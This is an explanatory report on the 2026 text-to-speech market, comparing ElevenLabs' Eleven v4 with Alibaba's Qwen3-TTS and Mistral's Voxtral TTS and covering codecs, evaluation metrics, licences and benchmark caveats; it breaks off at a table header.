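# Eleven v4 and its rivals in the 2026 text-to-speech market

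## How modern text-to-speech works, how it is judged, and where ElevenLabs stood before v4

Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns text into spoken audio. Publishers use it to narrate books and news, studios use it to dub video, and companies use it to voice the automated agents that answer their phones. ElevenLabs, which Piotr Dabkowski and Mati Staniszewski founded in 2022, sells TTS as an online service. On 28 September 2026 it released two new models, Eleven v4 and the faster v4 Turbo. Earlier that year, Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, and Mistral, a French AI company, had published TTS models that anyone can download, and several other firms were selling hosted models that listeners preferred to ElevenLabs' older ones in blind comparisons.

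### From text to sound

*TigerTTS* (Kong, 2026) sorts recent systems roughly into two groups. In the first, a network predicts how long each speech sound should last, then generates the whole utterance in parallel. These systems are fast and do not skip words, but they tend to average over the many valid ways of saying a sentence, which makes the speech sound flat. In the second, a language model generates speech one small unit at a time, as a chatbot generates text. Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS and Mistral's Voxtral TTS are in the second group. ElevenLabs has disclosed less about how its models work. When it launched its first platform, it said only that they relied on high compression and an understanding of context (ElevenLabs, 2023).

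A user might want to hear the sentence "The train to Leeds leaves from platform nine at noon" in the voice of a colleague who has supplied a ten-second recording. The sentence lasts about four seconds at an ordinary pace.

The recording first goes through a speech tokenizer, also called a codec. *Rethinking Speech Codecs* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, which has three parts. An encoder converts the waveform into a much shorter series of vectors, one for each brief slice of time, or frame. A quantiser then replaces each vector with whole numbers. In the most common method, each number is the index of the closest entry in a learned table called a codebook, and further codebooks can record what the earlier ones left over (residual vector quantisation). Finite scalar quantisation instead rounds each dimension of the vector to one of a few fixed levels, without a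 learned table. Finally, a decoder turns the numbers back into a waveform.

The codec in *Voxtral TTS* (Liu, Tacnet et al., 2026) uses 12.5 frames per second and 37 numbers, or tokens, per frame. It compresses the colleague's ten seconds of audio from 240,000 samples to 125 frames, or 4,625 tokens. One token in each frame is semantic and mainly carries what the speaker says. The other 36 are acoustic and carry how it sounds. Developers obtain this split by training one codebook to agree with a separate network that already processes speech, such as a speech recogniser.

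The language model then takes the tokens of the recording, followed by the text about the train, and predicts the first frame of new speech. It adds that frame to its input, predicts the second, and continues until it produces a marker for the end of the audio. Engineers call this autoregressive generation. The model treats the probability of the whole utterance as a product, p(c₁, …, c_N) = ∏ p(c_k | c₁, …, c_(k−1), text, recording), where c_k is the k-th frame. At 12.5 frames per second, the sentence takes 50 rounds. This is called zero-shot voice cloning because the model has not been trained on the colleague's voice and uses the recording only as part of the context it continues.

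Predicting every token of every frame with a large model would be slow, so many systems split the work. *FlexiCodec* (2025) traces this approach to VALL-E, a 2023 system in which a language model generated the first token of each frame and a second network filled in the others in parallel. Some later systems use flow matching for the fine detail. During training, the network receives a point on the straight line between random noise x₀ and a real sample x₁, and learns the velocity, x₁ − x₀, that leads from the noise to the sample. To generate, it starts from fresh noise and takes a few small steps in the direction it predicts. The decoder then converts the finished frames into sound. It can work in chunks, so playback can begin before the language model has finished the sentence.

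### Why the number of tokens per second matters

A codec's frame rate sets how many rounds the language model must run. The train sentence needs 50 rounds at 12.5 frames per second, 100 at 25 and 200 at 50. Because the autoregressive stage usually takes the most time, *FlexiCodec* ties a TTS system's efficiency directly to the frame rate. Developers can also reduce the number of rounds without changing the codec. Kong's system keeps 50 frames per second but predicts three at a time, using a rough draft from a smaller network, so it needs about 17 rounds per second of audio.

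Stability is harder to achieve because every predicted frame becomes input for the next, which carries small mistakes forward. *Stable Autoregressive Speech Generation with Low-Frame-Rate High-Dimensional Continuous Tokens* (Luo, Gu and Yao, 2026), a ByteDance paper, describes how these errors build up into drifting loudness, timbre or speaking rate and, in bad cases, collapsed audio. They can build up further in longer sequences. Kong adds a second cause, which is that a plain autoregressive model does not strictly track which word it has reached. It therefore tends to drop or repeat words, stop early or run past the end when it reads long sentences, rare words and strings of digits.

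Lowering the frame rate would help, but each frame would then cover more time and have to hold more information. Later stages cannot recover any detail the codec discards, yet keeping everything makes each frame harder to predict. Luo and colleagues consider it difficult to combine rich information, low error build-up and a simple model. Yang and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off by slowing only the semantic tokens, to 6.25 frames per second, because they reasoned that the content of speech changes about as slowly as its transcript. Speech models trained on their version of one existing codec had a word error rate of 2.3% on a standard test, compared with 4.7% for the original codec. However, they had also trained the codec to produce more predictable sequences, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the lower frame rate alone.

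Alibaba built versions of Qwen3-TTS at two rates, 12.5 and 25 frames per second. In *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that the larger 12.5-frame model got 1.24% of words wrong on short English clips, compared with 1.49% for its 25-frame counterpart. On texts of 200 to 2,000 words, the 25-frame model did better, with an error rate between 1.2% and 1.6% (the report prints two different figures), compared with 2.8% for the 12.5-frame model. The two tokenizers differ in more than rate, and Hu and colleagues suspect that the 25-frame tokenizer's semantic tokens help it on long texts. Still, the results show that a low frame rate does not guarantee stable speech, and that the model that does best on short clips may not be the best one for an audiobook.

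### What the measures capture and what they miss

Those percentages are word error rates (WER), and lower is better. An evaluator runs the generated audio through a speech recogniser and compares the transcript with the original text. The formula is WER = (S + D + I) / N, where S counts substituted words, D deleted words, I inserted words, and N the words in the original. Suppose the text is "The train to Leeds leaves from platform nine at noon" and the recogniser returns "The train to Leeds leaves from from platform five at". The transcript adds a second "from", replaces "nine" with "five", and omits "noon". Three errors in ten words give a WER of 30%.

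Real scores are far smaller. Hu and colleagues list 14 systems on the short English clips, all scoring between 1.24% and 2.97%. The gap between their own two models, 1.24% and 1.49%, is one word in 400. At that level the recogniser's own mistakes begin to matter, and laboratories use different recognisers. Mistral scored its model with its own, and Alibaba did the same for the long texts. Figures from separate papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking. *Discrete Audio Tokens* (2025), a survey with its own experiments, compares the generated speech with the recogniser's transcript of a genuine recording, which cancels some of the recogniser's errors. But it also generates ten samples for each prompt and keeps the one with the lowest WER, so its scores are better than a customer would typically get from a single attempt.

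WER also gives every word the same weight. Saying "five" instead of "nine" in a platform announcement sends the passenger to the wrong platform, but it adds no more to the WER than leaving out "the". WER also doesn't measure expression, so a completely flat voice can get a perfect score of zero.

Speaker similarity measures how closely a cloned voice matches the original speaker's. A network trained to tell speakers apart turns the reference recording and the generated clip into two vectors, a and b, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, (a · b) / (|a||b|). Higher is better, and identical vectors score 1. The score depends on the network used, so it is also hard to compare across papers, and it doesn't measure how well the voice performs the text. Liu and colleagues saw this second limitation when they adjusted a setting that ties their model more tightly to its inputs. Nearly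 all the automatic scores rose, including speaker similarity, but listeners inside the company found that the voice stuck too closely to the reference recording and missed the emotion in the text.

UTMOS is a neural network that predicts the mean opinion score, the average rating that a panel of listeners would give a clip, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. It is cheap and needs no panel. Liu and colleagues judged it "only weakly correlated with human preference" and poorly calibrated across languages, and their own results support the second criticism. Voxtral TTS and two ElevenLabs models all scored about 4.3 in English and between 2.8 and 3.0 in French. All three may really be that much worse in French, but a predictor whose scores shift with the language would produce the same pattern. The score can be used to compare models within one language, but even there it can mislead. ElevenLabs'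 Flash v2.5 beat its v3 on most of the automatic measures, yet human listeners preferred v3.

Researchers still need people to judge naturalness and emotion. In a blind pairwise test, a listener hears two versions of a sentence without knowing which model made which, and picks the better one. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Liu and colleagues used native speakers as listeners and converted all clips to the same audio format so that recording quality would not reveal which model made them. Listeners could also answer that both versions were good or both bad. The win rate left out these ties, which is common practice, so it doesn't show how often the difference was too small to matter.

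A win rate can also change with the prompts, voices or listeners, and it doesn't measure speed, price or rare but serious errors. Small samples make it less reliable. One of Mistral's tests used 77 prompts with three listeners each, which yields at most 231 votes. Even if those votes were independent, chance alone could move the result by about six points either way, so a 55% win rate could easily come from two equally good models. Public leaderboards collect many more votes and convert them into Elo scores, using a rating system that began in chess.

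### Open weights, closed models and two licences

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers the network learned, can be downloaded. Anyone with suitable hardware can run it, inspect it and train it further on new voices, as far as its licence allows. The maker may still keep the training data private. A closed model is available only as a service, and the customer typically sends text to an API and pays by the character. ElevenLabs also offers private deployments of its closed models, which run inside the customer's own cloud account and keep the text and audio on the customer's network.

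Alibaba released Qwen3-TTS under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model free of charge, including for profit. A company can therefore put the model into a paid product or sell access to it in competition with Alibaba. Anyone who redistributes it must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they have changed. The licence also grants rights under the contributors' relevant patents, but a user who brings a patent suit over the software loses those rights.

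Mistral licensed Voxtral TTS under CC BY-NC, a Creative Commons licence that lets users copy and adapt the work for non-commercial purposes if they credit the source. It grants no patent rights. Whether a use is allowed depends on its purpose rather than the kind of organisation, so it is unclear whether a company may test the weights internally before deciding what to buy. A paid call-centre product is clearly commercial, and its operator needs separate terms from Mistral.

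### ElevenLabs' models before v4

ElevenLabs (2026) dates its first model, the English-only Eleven v1, to 2022, although the public beta opened only in January 2023. Multilingual v2 followed in August 2023, as Gilbane's *ElevenLabs releases Eleven Multilingual v2* (2023) reported. It launched with 28 languages and became the company's standard choice for voiceovers and audiobooks. ElevenLabs (2024) introduced the Flash models for live conversation in December 2024. Flash v2.5 handled 32 languages, and the company conceded in *Meet Flash* that it had given up a little quality and emotional depth for speed. Eleven v3 put expressiveness ahead of speed. The test version, which the company presented in *Introducing Eleven v3 (alpha)* in June 2025, covered more than 70 languages, could generate dialogue between several speakers, and followed directions such as "whispers" or "sighs" in the script,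 but it was too slow and unreliable for live use. Eleven v3 became generally available in February 2026, according to Blockchain News' *Eleven v3 Latest Release* (2026). By then, according to Reeve in *Eleven v3 is Now Generally Available*, users preferred it to the test version 72% of the time, and its error rate on phone numbers, formulas and similar notation had fallen from 15.3% to 4.9% in the company's internal test.

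Rivals have tested their models against different ElevenLabs models. Hu and colleagues compared Qwen3-TTS with Multilingual v2, which was almost two and a half years old when their report appeared in January 2026. Liu and colleagues used Flash v2.5 and v3. ElevenLabs built Flash v2.5 for speed, which limits what a win over it shows, and a win over Multilingual v2 reveals little about how a model compares with v3. Multilingual v2 is still a reasonable baseline, because even after the release of v4, ElevenLabs recommends it to customers who want the most stable long recordings.

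## What ElevenLabs released in September 2026

Eleven v3 could already follow directions in a script, perform dialogue and speak more than 70 languages. Eleven v4 does the same things, and ElevenLabs mostly argues that it does them better. *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026) illustrates the aim with the line "I need you to stay calm". A doctor would say it gently to a frightened patient, while a character in a game might shout it to a squad before a battle. Because the words are the same, the model has to work out the right delivery from the surrounding text or the user's instructions.

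ElevenLabs released two versions. Eleven v4 is for audiobooks, voiceovers and other recordings, where a producer can wait for the audio and generate it again if it is wrong. Eleven v4 Turbo is for live conversation. The company advertises a median delay for Turbo of about 100 or 150 milliseconds, depending on what it includes in the measurement.

### Directing the performance

Users direct both models with audio tags, which are instructions in square brackets that the model follows instead of reading aloud. One example in the launch post begins "[sleepy drowsy voice] Mmm, five more minutes. [yawning]". The first tag sets the tone, and the second marks where the yawn should come. Tags have no fixed vocabulary, so users can write them in ordinary language, such as "[said angrily in French accent]". They can also request background sounds, with tags such as "[light rain]" or "[phone buzzing]".

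ElevenLabs trained v4 to produce sound effects as well as speech, so the model sometimes treats a direction for the voice as a sound effect, or the reverse. A tag like "[thunderous]" could describe a voice or the sound of thunder. ElevenLabs' *Best practices*, a guide for developers, warns of this problem and recommends explicit wording such as "[low, gravelly voice]".

How well a tag works also depends on the voice. A voice whose original recordings include whispering will whisper more convincingly than one whose recordings don't. From early testing, ElevenLabs expects v4 to follow the whispering tag with either kind of voice, but less reliably when the recordings contain no whispering. It advises customers to try each tag with the voice they plan to use.

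The tags replace Speech Synthesis Markup Language (SSML), an older and more exact system that many TTS services accept. In SSML, a writer can specify a pause of 1.5 seconds or a slower speaking rate. Eleven v4, like v3, does not support it. Limebear's *What are Audio Tags?* lists substitutes: "[pause]", an ellipsis or a line break for a timed pause, "[drawn out]" for slow speech, capital letters for emphasis, and an emotional tag such as "[excited]" for a higher pitch. These are easier to write but not equivalent, because the model decides how long an ellipsis lasts, and a speaker can raise their pitch without sounding excited. Someone fitting narration to a finished video may therefore still have to adjust the timing in an audio editor, and a company with many SSML scripts would have to rewrite them.

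Users who don't want to write tags can press the "Enhance" button in ElevenLabs' web application. It sends the script to a language model, which inserts tags where they seem to fit. The model is instructed to keep the original wording, but it may add capitals, ellipses and question or exclamation marks for emphasis.

In v4, users can specify the pronunciation of a difficult name or technical term by writing it in the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA) between forward slashes, so "/ˌbaɪoʊˈkemɪstri/" produces "biochemistry". The older method used XML-style tags, which only one earlier model, Flash v2, accepts. ElevenLabs says IPA is more consistent in v4 than before but still varies between voices and phrases. For a word that must be right, it suggests generating the audio more than once and keeping the best version, which is practical for an audiobook but not for an agent on a live telephone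 call.

For dialogue, the user assigns a voice to each speaker and submits the whole exchange at once. The model can then fit each reply to the line before it, which is harder when a producer generates the lines separately and joins the recordings. Tags such as "[interrupting]" and "[overlapping]" let one speaker cut into another's sentence. XYZ's *ElevenLabs wants AI to sound human* reported that Staniszewski introduced the model before its release by playing an audience a conversation about Warsaw.

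### Cloned voices and 90 languages

Eleven v4 can clone a voice from a ten-second recording, according to Webrazzi's *ElevenLabs, 90'dan fazla dili destekleyen Eleven v4 ve v4 Turbo'yu tanıttı* (2026). Staniszewski and Dabkowski attribute the quality of v4's voices to a new method of capturing a speaker's identity, which they say keeps the voice consistent through a long conversation or audiobook. The model also supports Professional Voice Clones, the company's higher-grade clones. These could sound worse in v3 than in earlier models, so customers who owned one had a reason not to upgrade.

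A cloned voice can also speak languages that the original speaker doesn't know. The launch post says it will take on a native accent while remaining recognisable, and will no longer slip back towards its original accent partway through. These goals partly conflict, because an accent is part of how a person sounds. If a model copies everything in a ten-second recording of a Polish speaker, it will copy the Polish accent into its Spanish. It has to separate the speaker's features from those of the language. Speaker similarity scores are a poor check on this, since they can fall when the accent changes. It would be better to have native speakers judge the accent and people who know the original voice judge the likeness. The post includes audio samples, some in Catalan and Spanish, so readers can form their own impression.

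ElevenLabs' *Models*, the reference page for its API, lists 91 languages for v4 and v4 Turbo. Additions since v3 include Amharic, Lao, Shona and Zulu. Chichewa, Irish and Yoruba were on v3's list but are not on the new one. v4 may still support them, because the word "including" before the list suggests it may be incomplete, but a customer who produces Irish audio with v3 should check that v4 supports Irish before switching.

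ElevenLabs' language list for v4 doesn't show how well the model speaks each language. Wolof and Kamba have the same status on it as English, although developers generally have far less recorded speech to train on in languages like these two. The v4 entries include no error rates, whereas ElevenLabs reports an average word error rate across 102 languages for its latest speech recogniser.

### Long texts and the two versions

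When v4 came out, a single request could hold 10,000 characters, or about ten minutes of audio. ElevenLabs has since raised the limit to 100,000 characters for both v4 and v4 Turbo. A 500,000-character novel, which is a little over eight hours of audio, now needs five requests instead of 50, so there are far fewer joins where the voice or pace might change.

| Model | Languages | Longest request | Main use |
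|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven v4 | 90+ | 100,000 characters (about 100 minutes) | Narration, characters, dialogue |
| Eleven v4 Turbo | 90+ | 100,000 characters (about 100 minutes) | Live agents and assistants |
| Eleven v3 | 70+ | 5,000 characters (about 5 minutes) | Expressive speech, previous generation |
| Multilingual v2 | 29 | 10,000 characters (about 10 minutes) | Stable long recordings |
| Flash v2.5 | 32 | 40,000 characters (about 40 minutes) | Fast, low-cost speech |

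The higher limit does not show that v4 stays stable for 100 minutes, and the documentation is mixed on this. It recommends v4 for audiobooks and says it reliably preserves the speaker across long texts, but still ranks Multilingual v2 as the most stable on long recordings. An audiobook producer would have to weigh a more expressive reading against the risk of redoing parts of it.

The two versions of v4 share languages, tags and voice cloning, but ElevenLabs lists dialogue between several speakers as a feature of Eleven v4 only, not Turbo. Eleven v4 takes a finished script and returns the audio. For Turbo, the documentation points developers to a websocket, a connection that stays open so that they can send text as a language model writes it and receive audio at the same time.

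ElevenLabs also tuned Turbo together with ElevenAgents, its platform for voice agents. Staniszewski and Dabkowski present this as an advantage over companies that assemble agents from several vendors' models. The joint tuning also means a developer who uses Turbo with a different speech recogniser and language model may not get the performance ElevenLabs demonstrates on its own platform.

### What ElevenLabs has not disclosed

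The launch post describes v4 as "built on an entirely new architecture" and explains the benefits for users, such as cleaner audio and a better sense of tone, but not how the architecture works. Neither that explanation nor the documentation's entries for v4 includes a parameter count, a description of the training data, a codec design or a reference to a technical paper. They also don't specify whether the model generates speech one frame at a time, as Qwen3-TTS and Voxtral TTS do.

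The method for capturing a speaker's identity is equally unclear. It could be a separate network that condenses the recording into a set of numbers, a new way of feeding the recording to the main model as context, or something else. According to the post, Turbo "brings that same technology" to live use, which could describe a smaller model of the same design or the same model with faster settings.

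Commercial secrecy of this kind is normal for closed models, but it limits what outsiders can learn from the release. If v4 is better than v3, the cause could be the architecture, more or cleaner recordings, or a different final stage of training, and nobody outside the company can run experiments to determine which. Researchers can only send v4 text and study the audio it returns, whereas they can examine Alibaba's and Mistral's models directly and read the papers that describe them.

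### How listeners judged it

Besides v4's first place on the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, ElevenLabs' main evidence for the model's quality is its own preference test. In blind comparisons with competing models, about 75% of listeners preferred v4, and its win rate against individual rivals ranged from 65% to 81%. On the usual Elo scale, those two win rates correspond to leads of about 108 and 252 points.

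These margins are large, but what they mean depends on the choice of rivals and prompts. A company can raise its average by including weak rivals, and neither figure shows by itself that v4 beat Voxtral TTS or any Qwen model. A script full of laughter and whispering would favour v4, which ElevenLabs built for emotional range, while a list of appointment times might not.

How the company counts ties could matter just as much. Suppose 100 people compare v4 with a rival, and 39 prefer v4, 21 prefer the rival and 40 hear no real difference. If the company drops the ties, v4 wins 65% of the remaining votes, even though most listeners did not prefer it. If the company splits the ties evenly, v4's share falls to 59%.

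An independent test by Askable Labs (2026), a research group with its own panel of listeners, supports a more cautious view. The group took 100 passages spoken with some emotion from recorded interviews and had TTS models read the transcripts. Listeners compared the versions in blind pairs and could declare a tie. The English study covers 17 models and the original human recordings, with 15,217 comparisons. Askable Labs published the first results in July and added v4 in October.

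Eleven v4 came first in English, but its two-point lead over Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS was far smaller than the margin of error. Two other models also scored too close to v4 to be distinguished from it, so Askable Labs declined to name a winner. The test also included Mistral's Voxtral Mini and Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.1 Flash, which both scored lower than v4. The Qwen model is hosted, so its score does not measure the open-weight Qwen3-TTS.

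In Askable's data, Eleven v4 lost 420 of its 1,630 English comparisons, or about 26%. It won or tied the other 74%, which looks similar to ElevenLabs' own figure of 75%. But Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS lost only 29% of its comparisons, and the two models were practically level. Both did well on average because the field contained many weaker systems. The lowest win rate ElevenLabs reported, 65%, is harder to reconcile with that near tie. Either its test left out the strongest of these rivals, or its prompts, voices or listeners suited v4 better than Askable's did.

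Emotion and tone predicted listeners' overall preference better than naturalness or accuracy did, which helps explain the result, since ElevenLabs designed v4 for emotional range. Listeners rarely complained about the character of v4's voice, and they praised its hesitations more often than they criticised them. In comments on v4's 420 losses, though, 34 listeners called it dramatic or over the top and six called it flat, compared with 13 of each for Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS. These counts are small and come from a keyword search, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the emotional range ElevenLabs advertises most can put some listeners off, and that a bank or a clinic might want to restrain it.

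The result was clearer in French, where Eleven v4 led the second-placed model, Eleven v3, by 97 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 63 to 136. Eleven v4 also ranked first in Spanish. The French result supports the claim that v4 improved on v3 outside English, at least in a widely spoken European language. The study didn't test the promise that a cloned voice can move from one language to another. Its English passages averaged only 645 characters, so it provides little evidence of how v4 would handle a whole chapter.

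### The announcements in New York

ElevenLabs held a summit in New York on 11 November, six weeks after the release. *Building the interaction layer for AI* (Murphy, 2026) describes several new models and tools, most of them still to come. ElevenLabs previewed one of them, Interaction Engine, which controls when a voice agent speaks and when it stops because the caller has interrupted. It can also use a different language model for each part of a call, with a cheap one for simple questions and a more capable one for difficult requests. Interaction Engine does not generate speech, but an agent that starts talking at the wrong moment will seem unnatural however good its voice is.

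The company also presented Scribe v3 Medical, a speech recogniser for healthcare that can tell apart drug names such as cycloserine, a treatment for tuberculosis, and cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune system. A similar model for financial services is in development. By late November the documentation listed a live medical version, but only in early access and within ElevenAgents.

The announcement most relevant to competition with open-weight models was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a customer's own data. Staniszewski told the audience that in the coming months ElevenLabs would help businesses fine-tune its voice models and certain open-source language models. A business would supply data from its live calls and choose a measure to improve, such as reliability or customer satisfaction, and ElevenLabs' researchers would help with the training. Murphy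 reports that Staniszewski compared this to each company having its own reinforcement learning system, in which a model learns from scores given to its output.

It is unclear how well this would work for a voice. A caller's satisfaction score depends on whether the agent solved the problem and how long that took, so it is of little use in judging whether the agent should have spoken more softly. Correct pronunciation of product names is an easier target, because a company can check each recording against the right pronunciation.

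ElevenLabs is offering expert help to businesses that would rather not tune a voice model alone. Customers with the skills can already do this themselves with an open-weight model. ElevenLabs has not said which voice models it will include or whether it will let customers run the tuned versions outside its service.

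## Qwen3-TTS, Alibaba's open-weight model family

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3-TTS on 22 January 2026. The models come in two sizes, with about 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and generate speech in ten languages: Chinese, English, Japanese, Korean, German, French, Russian, Portuguese, Spanish and Italian. The team trained them on more than five million hours of speech. Under the Apache 2.0 licence, a company that pays ElevenLabs by the character could instead run Qwen3-TTS on its own machines and pay only for the computing.

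Alibaba also uses the name Qwen3-TTS for closed models. The software developer Simon Willison noted in September 2025 that Qwen3-TTS-Flash, an earlier model, was available only through Alibaba's API. A score or price for "Qwen3-TTS" may therefore refer to a closed model.

### Which models Alibaba released

Hu and colleagues' *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* lists ten models, five for each of two speech tokenizers, and announces the release of the complete family. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-TTS Family is Now Open Sourced* gives the same impression. But Qwen's installation guide offers only five models, all of which use the 12.5 Hz tokenizer (12.5 frames per second). Qwen promises the others "in the near future".

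| Downloadable model | Sizes | What it does | Follows style instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.6B, 1.7B | Clones a voice from about three seconds of audio | No |
| CustomVoice | 0.6B, 1.7B | Speaks in one of nine preset voices | 1.7B only |
| VoiceDesign | 1.7B | Invents a voice from a written description | Yes |

None of these five models can both clone a voice and follow instructions about how to speak. Only one of the ten can, and it is among the five 25 Hz models missing from the guide. Eleven v4, by contrast, accepts audio tags with a cloned voice. For invented characters, Qwen suggests creating a short clip with VoiceDesign and giving it to Base to clone. This keeps the character's voice consistent across many lines, but Base still takes no instructions for individual lines.

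Five of the preset voices belong to native Chinese speakers, two to English speakers, and one each to a Japanese and a Korean speaker. Every voice can speak all ten languages, but Qwen recommends using each in its native language. A German or Spanish publisher would therefore probably do better to clone a local narrator.

In August 2026, the smallest preset-voice model's page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, showed 1.34 million downloads in the previous month. The number of users is smaller, because one company's servers can download the model many times. On that page, Qwen also advertises style control by instruction, which contradicts both its installation guide and the technical report. The 1.7B version is the better choice for developers who need that control.

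### The two tokenizers

The 25 Hz tokenizer represents each frame with a single number that identifies one of 32,768 codebook entries. Hu and colleagues built it from Qwen2-Audio, an earlier Alibaba model that takes speech as input. They inserted a quantiser partway through its encoder and trained the network to transcribe speech, so that the codes had to carry the words. They then added a decoder that reconstructs a mel-spectrogram, a map of a sound's energy at each pitch over time, which pushed the codes to carry some of the speaker's sound as well. The extra detail made the words harder to recover, and the error rate on an English transcription test rose from 7.5% to 10.4%.

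One code per frame still leaves out much of what makes a voice distinctive. When the model generates speech, a flow-matching network fills in the missing detail as it converts the codes into a mel-spectrogram, and another network converts the spectrogram into a waveform.

The flow-matching network processes each block of eight codes together with the three blocks before it and the one after. (Hu and colleagues call this a context of four blocks, although they list five.) It therefore cannot start on the first block until the language model has produced 16 codes, enough for 640 milliseconds of speech. The first block covers 320 milliseconds, but the waveform network needs a further 130 milliseconds of context, so the first packet contains only about 190 milliseconds of sound.

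The 12.5 Hz tokenizer, which Alibaba labels "12Hz", avoids this wait. It represents each frame with 16 numbers, each from a codebook of 2,048 entries. The first number encodes semantic information, and WavLM, an existing speech network, guided its training. The other 15 encode acoustic information using residual quantisation. Hu and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder against a discriminator, a network used to make the reconstructed audio sound more natural.

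Both halves of this tokenizer are causal, so they use only the current frame and earlier ones. The decoder is a small convolutional network that can turn each frame into 80 milliseconds of sound as soon as the language model finishes generating it, but Alibaba sends four frames at a time to reduce overhead. In Alibaba's own tests, the 1.7B model delivered its first audio in 101 milliseconds with this tokenizer and 150 milliseconds with the 25 Hz one.

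The 12.5 Hz tokenizer stores almost six times as much information per second as the 25 Hz tokenizer, despite its lower frame rate. The 25 Hz tokenizer chooses one of 32,768 entries per frame, which takes 15 bits, so it uses 25 × 15 = 375 bits per second. The 12.5 Hz tokenizer makes 16 choices per frame, each among 2,048 entries and taking 11 bits, so it uses 12.5 × 16 × 11 = 2,200 bits per second. The lower frame rate halves the number of rounds the main language model must run, and the extra information is why a simple decoder is enough.

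Hu and colleagues tested the 12.5 Hz tokenizer by compressing and reconstructing 2,620 English recordings. Speaker similarity between the originals and the reconstructions was 0.95, compared with 0.87 for Mimi, the codec whose design they followed. The Mimi version they tested has the same frame rate and the same number and size of codebooks, so the improvement must come from the network or its training rather than from a higher bitrate.

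### From text to frames

Qwen3-TTS handles text and speech as two parallel tracks. At each step, the language model receives a piece of text and the latest speech frame, joined into one input, and predicts the next frame. The model can start speaking when the first word arrives, even if a chatbot is still writing the rest of the sentence. For example, "The train to Leeds leaves from platform nine at noon" has about a dozen text tokens but takes 50 frames to say. The text runs out well before the speech does, so the model must track which words it has already spoken.

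For each frame, the main network predicts only the semantic code, and a smaller multi-token prediction (MTP) module then predicts the 15 acoustic codes. This order can be seen in a version of the 0.6B model converted for phoonnx, a TTS program. The main network has 28 layers and runs once per frame. The MTP module takes the main network's internal state and the semantic code, then predicts the acoustic codes one after another. The train sentence therefore needs 50 runs of the main network and 750 predictions from the MTP module. The model combines each frame's 16 codes into one input for the next step, so each new frame can build on the sound of the last one as well as its words.

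The 25 Hz models have no MTP module, because each frame has only one code. They leave the acoustic detail to the flow-matching decoder.

Users can clone a voice from a recording in two ways. In the simpler one, a speaker encoder condenses the recording into a vector, called a speaker embedding, that represents the voice. In the default method, called in-context learning, the model also receives the recording and its transcript, and continues in the same voice. Qwen warns that using the embedding alone may reduce the quality of the clone.

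### Training in six stages

Pre-training had three stages. In the first, the models learned the basic relationship between text and speech from the full five million hours of recordings, whose source the paper does not identify. In the second, Hu and colleagues continued training on higher-quality data, because noisy recordings had taught the models to add or invent words. In the third, they raised the maximum sequence length from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens and included more long recordings. If each frame takes one position, the new limit is about 44 minutes of speech at 12.5 frames per second.

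Post-training began with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of clips that people have compared. It trains the model to make the preferred clip more likely relative to the rejected one. For a preferred clip a and a rejected clip b, the standard method minimises −log σ(β[log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))]). Here π is the probability the model now gives a clip, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point.

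The next stage used GSPO, a reinforcement learning method. The model generates several spoken versions of the same text, a set of rules scores them, and training makes the better-scoring versions more likely. Hu and colleagues do not specify the rules. If one rule rewards speech that a recogniser transcribes correctly, the training directly targets the measure they use in most of their tests.

In the last stage, Alibaba fine-tuned the models on particular speakers to produce the preset voices. It trained one of these, an American voice called Aiden, on recordings in a single language, but the voice could speak all ten. With the 12.5 Hz 1.7B model, Aiden's word error rate was 0.9% in English and Chinese and 2.7% in Portuguese. Alibaba also publishes fine-tuning instructions, so a company can try the same with its own narrator.

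### Accuracy and likeness of cloned voices

Alibaba's best-known result comes from the Seed-TTS test. *TaDiCodec* (2025) describes the test's main sets as 1,000 English and 2,000 Chinese samples from public collections. According to *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026), the model receives about three seconds of speech from a speaker who was not in its training data and reads a new text. The 12.5 Hz 1.7B Base model had the lowest English error rate in Alibaba's comparison, 1.24%. Its Chinese error rate was 0.77%, slightly higher than the 0.71% of CosyVoice 3, another Alibaba model.

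*Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026), a later Alibaba paper, reports an error rate of 2.14% on this test for human recordings in English, which is higher than Qwen3-TTS's. A recogniser evidently transcribes Qwen3-TTS more accurately than ordinary speakers, so a lower score would not necessarily mean better speech. The same paper reports that efforts to lower error rates consistently made speech less natural and expressive. Alibaba accepted a rate of 1.54% for its newer model.

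For other languages, Hu and colleagues used a test created by the Chinese company MiniMax. It has 100 sentences per language, with one male and one female cloned voice reading 50 each (*MiniMax-Speech*, 2025). At least one Qwen variant had a lower error rate than both MiniMax and ElevenLabs' Multilingual v2 in six of the ten languages: Chinese, English, Italian, Korean, French and Russian.

That count compares the best of four Qwen models with one model from each rival. On its own, the 12.5 Hz 1.7B model wins five languages, losing Korean narrowly to MiniMax. ElevenLabs has the lowest error rate in German, at 0.572%, and Portuguese, at 1.331%. Some gaps are tiny. In Spanish, ElevenLabs beats the 1.7B model by 0.042 percentage points, which is about half a word if the 100 sentences average 12 words each.

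The results are clearer for speaker similarity, where the 1.7B model scores higher than both rivals in all ten languages. Its lead over ElevenLabs ranges from 0.05 in Japanese to 0.24 in Italian.

The comparison with ElevenLabs was already dated, however, because it used Multilingual v2, a 2023 model. The ElevenLabs figures in Alibaba's report are identical to those MiniMax published in May 2025. They include a 16.026% error rate in Chinese, which makes ElevenLabs look especially weak in Alibaba's home market.

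*Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* provides a more current comparison. The paper ran Eleven v3 through the public API and compared it with the 12.5 Hz 1.7B Base model on CV3-Eval, another voice-cloning test. Figures from the two tests are not comparable.

| Error rate (%) | Qwen3-TTS, MiniMax test | Multilingual v2, MiniMax test | Qwen3-TTS, CV3-Eval | Eleven v3, CV3-Eval |
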